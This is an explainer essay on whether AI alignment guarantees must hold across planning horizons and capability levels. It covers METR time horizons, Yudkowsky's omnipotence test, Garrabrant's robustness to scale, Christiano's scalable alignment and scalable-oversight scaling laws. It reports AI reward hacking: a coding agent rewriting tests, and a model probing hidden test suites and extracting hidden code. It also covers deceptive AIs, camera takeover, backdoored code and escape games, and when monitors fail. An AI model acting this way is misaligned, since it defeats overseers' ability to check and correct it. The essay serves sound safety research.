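# Should AI alignment guarantees hold at every planning horizon and every level of capability?

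## What a guarantee, a horizon and a scale are

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Researchers propose techniques for training an AI, monitoring it, or limiting what it can access. They usually test a technique first on a small model, a short task or both, because these take fewer resources to study. Companies then build more capable models and give them longer tasks, and the technique may no longer work.

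Suppose a company trains a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software on its own, and checks its honesty on a thousand bug fixes that take ten minutes each. The agent never cheats. The company then asks it to build a payments system over a month. This job has hundreds of tests, some very hard to pass, and nobody reads every change. In the second week, the agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes whatever the code does. Nobody altered the agent between the two jobs, but the longer one gave it more chances to take a shortcut and more to gain from doing so.

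The behaviour in this hypothetical case has been observed in a real model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same software. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

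### Rewards, episodes and discounting

Agents like this learn partly by reinforcement learning, or scored trial and error. The agent's policy is a rule that takes in what the agent has observed so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A test suite, a human grader or another model gives the agent's actions a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, defines it as running from a set starting state to success, failure or a time-out. The reward count restarts with each episode.

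Later reward usually counts for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ once more. If r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later, training pushes the policy to raise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When every reward equals 1, this sum comes to 1/(1−γ). Researchers call that number the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps of future reward matter in training. It is 1 for γ = 0, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest in shrinking amounts. At γ = 1, the sum keeps growing until the episode ends.

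Suppose the coding agent gives up 1 unit of reward now by rewriting the test instead of doing something easy, and gains 5 units twenty steps later, when the full test suite runs.

| γ | Effective horizon | Present value of 5 units, 20 steps away | Net value of rewriting the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 4.09 | +3.09 |

Training discourages the trick at the two lower settings and rewards it at the highest. But looking further ahead can also discourage the trick. If it instead gains 1 unit at once and its discovery loses 5 units twenty steps later, every sign in the last column flips, and training rewards the trick only at the two lower settings. The formula alone doesn't show which case is more common.

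Myopic training is training with γ = 0, where only the immediate feedback on an action reinforces it. A myopic agent is one that does not choose its actions for their later consequences, regardless of how it was trained.

### Three things called a horizon

People use "horizon" for at least three things. Task length is the number of steps a task takes, or the time a skilled human needs to complete it. Chen and colleagues treat it as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of which system attempts the task. The training horizon is how far into the future rewards count during training. The episode length and discount factor determine it. The goal horizon is how far into the future the trained agent's own goals extend. Engineers choose the training horizon, but they have to infer the goal horizon from the agent's behavior or from what they can understand of its internal workings.

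The three often vary together, but they don't have to. Suppose an agent is trained only on ten-minute episodes, each of which goes better when the surrounding code is in good order. The agent may learn to value good code for its own sake, with no time limit on that aim. If it is then given a notebook file that survives from one session to the next, it could spend today's session preparing for the state of the code next month. No reward in training depended on anything that far ahead, but none discouraged the longer aim either, since an agent that cares about next month and one that doesn't can act identically for ten minutes. How often this happens is an empirical question, but the definition of an episode doesn't rule it out.

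Conversely, an agent trained on month-long episodes, with one reward at the very end, could learn a bundle of good habits ("run the tests after each edit") and never plan more than an hour ahead. Task length can also far exceed both episode length and how far ahead the agent plans. Chen and colleagues separate the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the loop of actions, stores memory and retries after errors, and they report that the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. So a company can lengthen the tasks its agent completes without retraining it, and a guarantee based on short training episodes then covers less than it seems to.

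### How METR measures capability in hours

"Scale" normally means the size of a model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. For safety, the resulting capability is what matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of capability, which is confusingly called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

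METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

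p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, b says how steeply success falls off as tasks lengthen, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p = ½ when t = h.

The number measures difficulty, not how long an AI can run by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could split them up, but they would be a very long job if measured in steps, as Chen and colleagues do. Unlike task length, the time horizon describes the model rather than the work, but a time horizon of a week does not show whether the model has aims that reach a week ahead.

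The figures have risen quickly. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the figures were doubling about every seven months. By March 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and declined to take the exact number literally. In May, METR posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

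*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update, published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new set of tasks are estimates.

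The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take people through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of one 40-hour week could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. A safety technique that still works when tasks go from 3 to 30 minutes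 may therefore have passed a much weaker test than the tenfold increase in length suggests.

The kind of task matters at least as much. METR's update included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal also relays estimates that the investor Ramez Naam calculated from two developers' internal data. At an 80% success rate, Naam put real-world horizons at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. "Capability C" is thus a convenient simplification, because a model has many capabilities. If a guarantee's limit is given in METR hours, that limit is based on tidy software tasks.

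### Failures and guarantees

The failures are mostly of two kinds. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without doing what its designers meant it to capture, for example by rewriting the test. METR's working definition of cheating is similar: exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals, for example by collecting passwords that might be useful or by blocking a shutdown. The discount factor is relevant to power-seeking because the benefits of resources tend to come later.

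Reward hacking also affects how capability is measured. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR estimated the model's long-task score at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Anyone who wants to claim that a technique is safe up to capability C first has to decide how to count cheating, which is one of the things the technique was supposed to prevent.

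A guarantee here means a reason to expect that a technique keeps failures below a stated level. It may be a theorem, an argument about incentives, or a measured bound. An incentive argument might be that the agent gains nothing by trying to rewrite the tests if they sit on a machine it cannot write to. That argument holds only until the agent is good enough to break into the machine. A measured bound might come from a thousand bug fixes with no cheating, which support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of cheating on similar fixes is below about 0.3%. To make the same claim about month-long builds, the company would need a thousand month-long builds with no cheating.

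This is also why METR's numbers can't be used directly as safety limits. They give the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a tolerable rate of serious failure is far lower than half. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. In the curve above, if b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

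### The question and four answers to it

Let F(T, H, C) be the failure rate per complete task of technique T at horizon H and capability C, and let ε be the highest acceptable failure rate. T must leave the AI useful, because otherwise switching the AI off would pass every test.

A uniform guarantee means that a single technique T keeps F(T, H, C) ≤ ε for every horizon H and every capability level C. A bounded guarantee requires this only for H ≤ H₀ and C ≤ C₀. A renewed guarantee divides the horizons and capability levels into ranges and allows a new T for each, provided that the next technique is ready before the AI leaves the current range. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a technique that covers the range from one work week to one work month would need a successor in a little over seven months.

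H can stand for any of the three horizons, and bounding one doesn't bound the others. For example, capping episodes at ten minutes limits the training horizon but not the goal horizon. If F is counted per task, long tasks are harder to guarantee even if the agent's character never changes. With a constant 0.1% chance of failure in each hour, a ten-minute fix fails about once in 6,000 tries, and a 160-hour month of work fails about 15% of the time. An average failure rate can also hide differences between tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. A safety technique with a 1% failure rate might likewise fail every time on one task in a hundred, which is worse if somebody can choose the task.

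Four positions compete over what to demand.

- Safety must not rest on an AI's limits: a design that would turn dangerous if the AI became much more capable is already flawed, even if the AI never gets there.
- Techniques should scale with foreseeable progress, so that the method that works on today's models keeps working on their successors without a fresh invention each time.
- Guarantees may be bounded and renewed, as long as developers state the range, notice when an AI is about to leave it, and have a replacement ready.
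- Planning horizons should stay short, so that the dangerous region of large H never comes into play and nobody has to guarantee anything there.

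## The view that safety must not rest on an AI's limits

In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a test for AI designs. In his Arbital article *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he imagines an AI that suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the program would then do serious harm, he considers that a bug, even if no AI will ever have such powers. The AI passes if it would stay aligned or fail safely, for instance by stopping to ask its users.

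Suppose the coding agent from the payments example leaves the tests alone only because they are on a machine it can't write to. Its safety rests on that limit, since an omnipotent version would rewrite the tests. An agent that aims to write working code and has no interest in faking a pass does better by this standard, whatever it has access to.

Yudkowsky compares an AI whose safety rests on its limits to rocket software that would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the fault even if the next such alignment were a century away, because the crash would mean that the code mishandles some more general case and the planets are just the example they happened to find. Similarly, an AI that would become harmful if it learned one particular fact probably has a wider fault that something more ordinary could trigger.

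He also doubts that anyone can be very confident about the most an advanced AI could do, or how fast it could do it. Designers may estimate these things, but he doesn't want the AI's safety to depend on the estimates being right.

### Pausing, whitelists and barriers

A developer's plan to watch for unexpected gains in capability and press a pause button works only if the gains come more slowly than people react. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect any unapproved new capability and pause until somebody approves it. The AI needn't know how to use sudden power safely, as long as it can notice that something strange has happened and stop.

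He prefers whitelists to blacklists for a similar reason. A blacklist forbids specific plans and allows everything else, so as an AI becomes more capable, it finds options that nobody thought to forbid. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As it improves, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it considers cocaine instead. They penalise the whole category of forcing drugs on people, and it considers paying humans to do it, then running advertisements for heroin. Each patch works only until the AI can think of the next option, and eventually the AI is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will.

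The argument applies only when the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, the options are too many to list, and the programmers can't specify exactly what they value. It doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because a designer can check every square.

A whitelist forbids any option that a user hasn't approved. If the coding agent's only rule is "never edit a test file", it can still edit the settings that decide which tests run. A rule that it may edit only the payments folder prevents this. But the agent could still write payments code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, so a list of permitted files isn't enough. Yudkowsky proposes whitelisting whole plans, which is much harder. It also makes the agent less useful, since a month-long project keeps running into things that nobody approved in advance.

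Barriers should be only a second line of defense. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though they don't intend it to. Designers should first assume that every barrier will fail and make an AI that stays harmless anyway. Then they should assume they got that wrong and add barriers suited to the powers the AI probably has, such as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. If the AI ever tests the cage, the designers should be shocked and look for the assumption that failed.

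Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. Directing an AI means giving it good aims in some domain, limiting it means that it doesn't think or act there at all, and opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding. Directing and limiting can pass the omnipotence test, but opposing can't, because an omnipotent AI would get through any barrier.

### Scaling up, scaling down and relative scale

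Garrabrant (2018) makes a less extreme demand in *Robustness to Scale*. He wants a proposal for an AI to keep working when the AI's capability changes, or at least to fail gracefully, and he distinguishes three kinds of change.

A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. In Garrabrant's example, designers expect an AI to do a task in a particular way, but it becomes clever enough to find ways they never considered, some of them disastrous. He suggests checking a proposal by imagining that the AI fully maximises whatever it is optimising for, which is close to Yudkowsky's test.

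Robustness to scaling down means that safety doesn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. In one thought experiment, an AI predicts what humans would approve of and acts only on that. If its predictions are perfect, it does nothing those people would reject. A weaker AI is more dangerous because its prediction errors can multiply as the system stacks many predicted humans together, until it pursues what looks like a random goal. Suppose a decision passes through 100 predicted judgments, the errors are independent, and one error ruins the result. If each prediction is 99.99% accurate, the whole chain is right 99% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the chance that the chain is right falls to 37%, and at 90% it is about one in 38,000.

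A uniform guarantee has to cover weak agents as well as strong ones, because every capable model was weak early in its training, and a model can be excellent at code while predicting people badly. Garrabrant doesn't expect a scaled-down system to keep working, only to fail gracefully, so for weak agents the guarantee can limit harm but can't promise success. A developer could answer that they can easily handle this by measuring whether the AI predicts people well enough and not using the technique until it does. That seems right where people know which ability matters and can test it. But if a technique needs a very capable AI, developers still can't try it first on a toy agent.

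In *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, one researcher explains why he changed his mind about this kind of robustness. He had once seen it as a complaint about solutions that work only in the limit, at a time when nobody had such a solution. He came to think it was useful against the common argument that solving one problem completely would solve alignment. For example, if interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, let researchers read everything an AI was thinking, they could catch each bad plan before the AI acted on it. The argument fails if their tools are very good but still miss some of what matters. He concludes that interpretability is worth pursuing but can't justify dropping other work.

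This stretches Garrabrant's idea, because the technique gets weaker rather than the AI. Conjecture's complaint is that some arguments depend on a near-perfect version of a technique, while researchers are working toward a much more modest one. That is more specific than saying that any technique fails if people carry it out badly enough.

Relative scale concerns how capable the parts of a system are compared with each other. Garrabrant describes a suggester that proposes plans and a verifier that looks for problems in them. If the suggester improves faster, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one plan in a million, and such plans score higher than any good plan. A suggester that draws 1,000 plans at random and submits the highest-scoring one has a 0.1% chance of submitting a bad plan. Even though the verifier hasn't changed, that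 chance rises to 63% with a million draws and above 99.99% with ten million.

Commenters have questioned how much this matters. One commenter on Garrabrant's post saw no general reason to expect a large gap between the two parts when both train in the same way. Another, on Arbital's omnipotence test page, argued that designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe. A reply said the system should then measure the gap and shut itself down if it grows too large. That precaution is sensible if somebody can measure the gap, but the two parts do different jobs, and equal size or training doesn't make them equally good at those jobs.

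### No rehearsal at the dangerous level

Yudkowsky later argued for the view without assuming omnipotence. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in 2022, he argues that at some level of capability an unaligned AI could kill everyone, and that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at that level. They can experiment freely on weaker systems, but they can't train a dangerous AI by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. Any alignment they achieve at safe levels therefore has to carry over to dangerous ones.

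Airlines did not have to get safety right from the start, because investigators could keep learning from crashes as flying became safer. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights, and notes that deaths per distance flown took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100.

Yudkowsky argues that alignment is hard to carry over from safe to dangerous levels of capability because some problems won't appear at safe levels. His main example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If half of superintelligence's alignment problems appear only after this one, that half will first appear in systems that may already be hiding their behaviour. Other problems may appear only at dangerous levels. For example, an AI can't seriously consider a takeover that would succeed until it is able to carry one out.

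Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if they forecast all the important problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real ones. He expects training against a toy version of a takeover to produce local patches that break in a much more capable system. In an earlier version of this worry, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that if one researcher thinks a flaw will disappear as systems get better at prediction and another disagrees, they may not find out who is right before it matters.

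He also expects several safeguards to fail at nearly the same time after a sharp gain in capability. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but late in their history, a burst of new technology, including contraception, broke the link between many of their drives and reproduction. This is a single case, and no engineers were monitoring the process.

He also doesn't think developers can stay below the dangerous level, because if one company stops at a safe, weak system, another will build a stronger one. But he says he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In the terms used earlier, he allows a very large failure rate ε but insists that the technique still work at high C.

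In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees about the first critical try but thinks people can learn a great deal from experiments before it. The no-rehearsal argument is only as strong as the claim that the important problems stay hidden. Reward hacking, at least, has shown up in models that people can still study safely. This is encouraging about reward hacking but weak evidence about problems nobody has seen yet.

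### Does failing the omnipotence test matter?

No AI can be omniscient. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this claim on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments help only a little. If an error doubles at a fixed interval, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten intervals. Some uncertainty at the scale of atoms can never go away. Heninger and Johnson think human behaviour may be partly unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate.

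So an AI might fail the test because of a plan that needs impossible knowledge, and that failure could be irrelevant to anything people will build. Commenters under the essay replied that an agent can have great power without predicting everything. A good pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where they can control it. An AI equal to trillions of clever people working together at a hundred times human speed still wouldn't be omniscient.

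That reply shows that very powerful AI is possible, but not that every failure of the test predicts harm at a level of capability some AI will reach. A coding agent fails the test if it looks for write access to the test machine every day and doesn't find it. An agent also fails if it would do harm only with powers that physics rules out, even if it never considers anything of the kind. Only the first agent is a problem today. It is hard to tell which kind of failure a design has, and designers do misjudge what is out of an AI's reach. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code in METR's tests, somebody had presumably assumed that hiding the code was enough to protect it.

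Alignment theorists often imagine unlimited resources. johnswentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, does this to identify the hard parts of the problem, since more data and computing power can't remove a difficulty that remains when both are infinite. The method supports the omnipotence test less than it seems to, because the test gives the extra power to the AI rather than to its designer. Extra resources can't make the designer's problem harder, since the designer can ignore them, but a more powerful AI does make it harder. A design that fails under omnipotence may therefore be adequate for a weaker AI.

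People also disagree about whether anything will push a real AI towards its rare failures. A February 2023 post, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, questioned whether safety has to withstand an active adversary when nobody is attacking the system. One commenter answered that the adversary is the system's own search, or the training process that produced it. In the suggester example, a flaw in one plan out of a million is harmless to an agent that picks plans at random, but almost certain to matter to one that ranks ten million. This seems to me the better argument for the view, because it assumes only a strong search, not omniscience.

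An alignment technique that has worked across a thousandfold range of capability may be near the end of its range, because properties that look the same at every scale usually hold over only some orders of magnitude. In a turbulent river, for example, large eddies break into smaller ones in a similar pattern across a wide range of sizes. The pattern holds only for eddies smaller than the river's depth and larger than about a millimetre, the size at which friction turns their motion into heat.

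The best answer is that some reasons for safety don't depend on scale. If an AI pauses whenever it meets something new and unapproved, it pauses whether that thing is small or vast. But some part of the AI has to recognise what is new, and that part can fail at some scale like any other. A guarantee that held only over a limited range of scales could still be valuable if the range were wide enough. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it grows tenfold in about a year, so a technique that held over three orders of magnitude would last about three years.

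Garrabrant is very worried by any plan that isn't strongly robust to scale, partly because he thinks AI is early on its growth curve and large differences could come quickly. But he also calls such robustness very difficult, and accepts that people may have to depend on systems without it and be careful not to push them too far. One example of the difficulty is in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent way to specify an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to cause it, and never found one. If nobody can meet the standard, insisting on it may leave developers with no technique at all, or with the ones they would have used anyway.

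A defender of the view can reply that "too far" needs a definite threshold, and that someone must be able to tell in advance when a model is about to reach it. Between May and November 2026, METR had no reliable measure above 16 hours, so a developer relying on a 20-hour limit could not have reliably told whether a new model had passed it.

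## The view that a technique should keep working as AI improves

Developers wouldn't have to find such a limit if a technique kept working as models improved. Christiano makes this the goal in an early Arbital essay, *Scalable AI control*. He used "AI control" to mean what most researchers now call alignment, though today the phrase usually means restraining an AI that may be misaligned. He calls a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI becomes more capable. A technique isn't scalable if it will eventually break down, or if researchers need a steady supply of new ideas to keep it going.

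This is a weaker requirement than the omnipotence test. AI doesn't advance along a single scale, so Christiano thinks it only makes sense to ask whether a technique keeps working under a particular kind of progress. He starts with foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimisation methods and richer classes of model. For reinforcement learning, this means imagining a system that gets better at earning reward until it always picks the output with the highest reward. He would like techniques to keep working after unforeseen advances too, but thinks the foreseeable ones are hard enough for now.

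He also allows some upkeep, since hardly any algorithm works unchanged in a very different setting. He would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a fixed amount of work to adapt each time. He objects if the adaptation needs insights that nobody has had yet, or a large share of all the work going into AI. A scalable technique is therefore close to a uniform guarantee over the foreseeable range, with a little extra work at each step. A renewed guarantee may need a new invention each time, which is hard to plan seven months ahead.

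Christiano guesses that doing nothing special would work, because developers will know how to make AI do what they want by the time they can make it do much at all. But he compares himself to a safety engineer at a car company, who can't stop work by assuming that the finished car will have every reasonable safety feature. For the same reason, he assumes that nobody will get better at designing rewards, although he finds that implausible.

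### The party planner and the driver

Christiano wants to minimise the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other values. A technique can let that gap grow by becoming less safe or less useful, and he gives an example of each.

Suppose a user asks a reinforcement learner to plan a party and presses a button to reward it if the plan is good. This works with a weak planner, because the user can tell a good plan from a bad one. But a world-class planner knows far more about parties than the user does, and the user rewards it for plans that look good. It might pick a caterer with beautiful photographs over one with a clean kitchen. A still more capable learner could earn more reward by deceiving or threatening whoever holds the button. The learner would not have these problems if it were planning parties for its own income, because it would then use all its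 skill to throw the most profitable party it could.

The other example is a self-driving car. Engineers record an expert's sensor readings and actions, train a model to predict what the expert would do, and let the model drive. Even if this works fairly well, the car will never drive much better than a human. When the car in front brakes, a person takes hundreds of milliseconds to react, and the model copies the delay. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 9 metres during a 0.3-second delay. A better learning system would only copy the delay more accurately, while a system designed to avoid crashes and arrive quickly could brake at once.

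The driver counts as an alignment failure even though it stays about as safe as the expert. If the safe method gives a worse product, companies will be tempted to replace it with one that pursues a stated goal, and then somebody has to state the goal correctly. The company with the payments project faces the same choice with its coding agent. An agent trained on test results learns to pass tests, while one trained to copy the company's engineers won't write much better software than they do.

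### Proposing an algorithm and trying to break it

Christiano later described in *My research methodology* (2021) how he searches for such techniques on paper. He wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training algorithm, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or produces an AI that can't compete with unaligned ones. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm. Otherwise he specifies the algorithm in more detail, which makes such stories easier to find, and repeats the process until the algorithm is precise enough to build.

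Christiano starts with human feedback, where an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan and people rate the predicted videos. The AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows them false footage that they would like. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the failure is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

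To fix this, the raters in the next story get AI assistants that point out what they have missed. The AI they are rating has learned about the world from an enormous amount of video, and it can predict things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The assistants can't break what it has learned into pieces small enough to check, so they can't warn the raters that hidden code is about to fake the camera feed.

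Christiano then considers making the AI search for a model of the world that people can understand. He first imagined this failing because the AI describes everything in terms of atoms and never mentions anything people care about. That failure turned out to be impossible, because the AI's computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. A milder failure remained possible, in which the AI's concepts are simpler than a description of every atom but still alien to people.

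The result of all this would be a guarantee in the form of an argument. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety, but at best some convincing reasons and several years in which people tried to think of a plausible failure and couldn't. He put the chance of finding a strategy that meets this standard at 25–50%. One commenter placed it third on a ladder of five standards:

1. The developer can tell a story about how the technique works.
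2. After a hard search for ways it could fail, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure.
4. After a hard search, nobody can think of a failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. Somebody can also write out an argument for safety from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected that many AI labs would settle for a story about how the technique works, and that labs with large, respected safety teams would check that failure isn't the most likely outcome. Christiano replied that there is no sharp line between implausible failures and impossible ones. He saw the written argument as a later stopping point, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone got that far.

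Another commenter noticed that Christiano's third standard asks for a technique whose failures nobody can think of, and such a technique could still fail. This matters more as AI improves, because a more capable AI can find options that its critics never imagined. What counts as plausible is also a matter of judgment. By Christiano's own account, around 2016 he was discussing a translation problem that threatened his assistant-based approach, but he only concluded by early 2018 that the approach needed fundamental additions.

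Yudkowsky had a different objection to Christiano's post, which originally called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange" failure. He replied that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch code that avoids it. Christiano reworded the sentence but kept his view. He compared the failure to a malicious zip file that makes a computer record every keystroke. Careless code may well allow this, he argued, but careful code should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. Both therefore want a design that rules the failure out, and they disagree mainly about how likely the failure is if nobody finds one.

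ARC, the research institute that Christiano founded, has since worked on estimating what a neural network does from its weights, without running it. One of its algorithms takes the weights of a simple network and estimates the average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling. If someone could estimate a coding agent's rate of cheating this way, a company wouldn't need a thousand month-long builds to measure it. That is still a long way off. ARC's estimate is accurate on average across possible settings of the weights, which doesn't guarantee that it is accurate for any particular network that a company has trained.

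### How large a gap is safe?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about relative scale on Arbital's omnipotence test page. Christiano thought designers could say how large a gap between two parts of a system is safe, while Yudkowsky wanted the system to limit the stronger part or shut down if the gap grew too large. Christiano thought it would be nice, but very ambitious, for a system to stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He also didn't expect huge differences to arise without the AI systems that design new ones noticing.

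Yudkowsky asked what would keep Christiano's system safe if the gap did open. A third reader pointed out that Christiano had called the situation unlikely but had not claimed it was safe.

An automatic shutdown seems worth having even if large gaps are unlikely, provided it doesn't take much to build and run. But it also needs a threshold, so both proposals require someone to work out how large a gap the weaker part can handle.

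Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to do this for overseers. Scalable oversight means supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play four games, each between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is secretly killing them off.
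- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. The Guard then inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides what happens.

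They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Under the formula, equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. A safety standard that allows the Guard to lose at most one game in 100 would require it to be about 800 points ahead in that game. A limit of one in 1,000 would require a lead of about 1,200 points.

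Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In Mafia, more capable models were better in both roles, but Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved and Houdinis hardly did. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, Houdinis improved quickly and Guards barely at all.

These slopes matter a great deal for Christiano's argument. Suppose the Guard's general rating is x and the Houdini's is x + d, and that ratings in the game rise in straight lines with slopes m_G and m_H. The Houdini's lead in the game is then

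b + m_H·d + (m_H − m_G)·x

where b is a constant for that game. If m_H is larger than m_G, as in Backdoor Code, the lead grows with x even when the gap d stays the same. A gap that is safe between two weak models could then be unsafe between two strong ones, so a developer who measured the safe gap once would have to keep measuring it. In the other three games, a constant gap becomes safer as both sides improve.

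The trends may not stay linear. Engels and colleagues also tested a counting game with a known winning strategy, and once models had found the strategy, further capability brought no benefit. An oversight task like that would be ideal for a uniform guarantee, as long as the Guard wins when both sides play perfectly. The Houdinis' performance in Backdoor Code might level off too. More capable Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Once nearly all their backdoors work, Houdinis can improve only by making them harder to spot. These models didn't do that, but stronger ones might.

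### Overseeing in several steps

A company could use a chain of models for oversight instead of having a weak model oversee a much stronger one directly. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1, the Guard has an 800-point advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini, and the final AI is 1,000 points above the first overseer. By the formula of Engels and colleagues, oversight succeeds 24% of the time in a single jump, 72% with a chain of overseers that takes two jumps, and 86% with six. But if the Guard has no advantage at equal capability, adding jumps lowers the success rate. Across a gap of 400 points, one jump succeeds 9% of the time and two jumps 6%.

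Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. Their estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. None of these rates is close to high enough to rely on, and the rate for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

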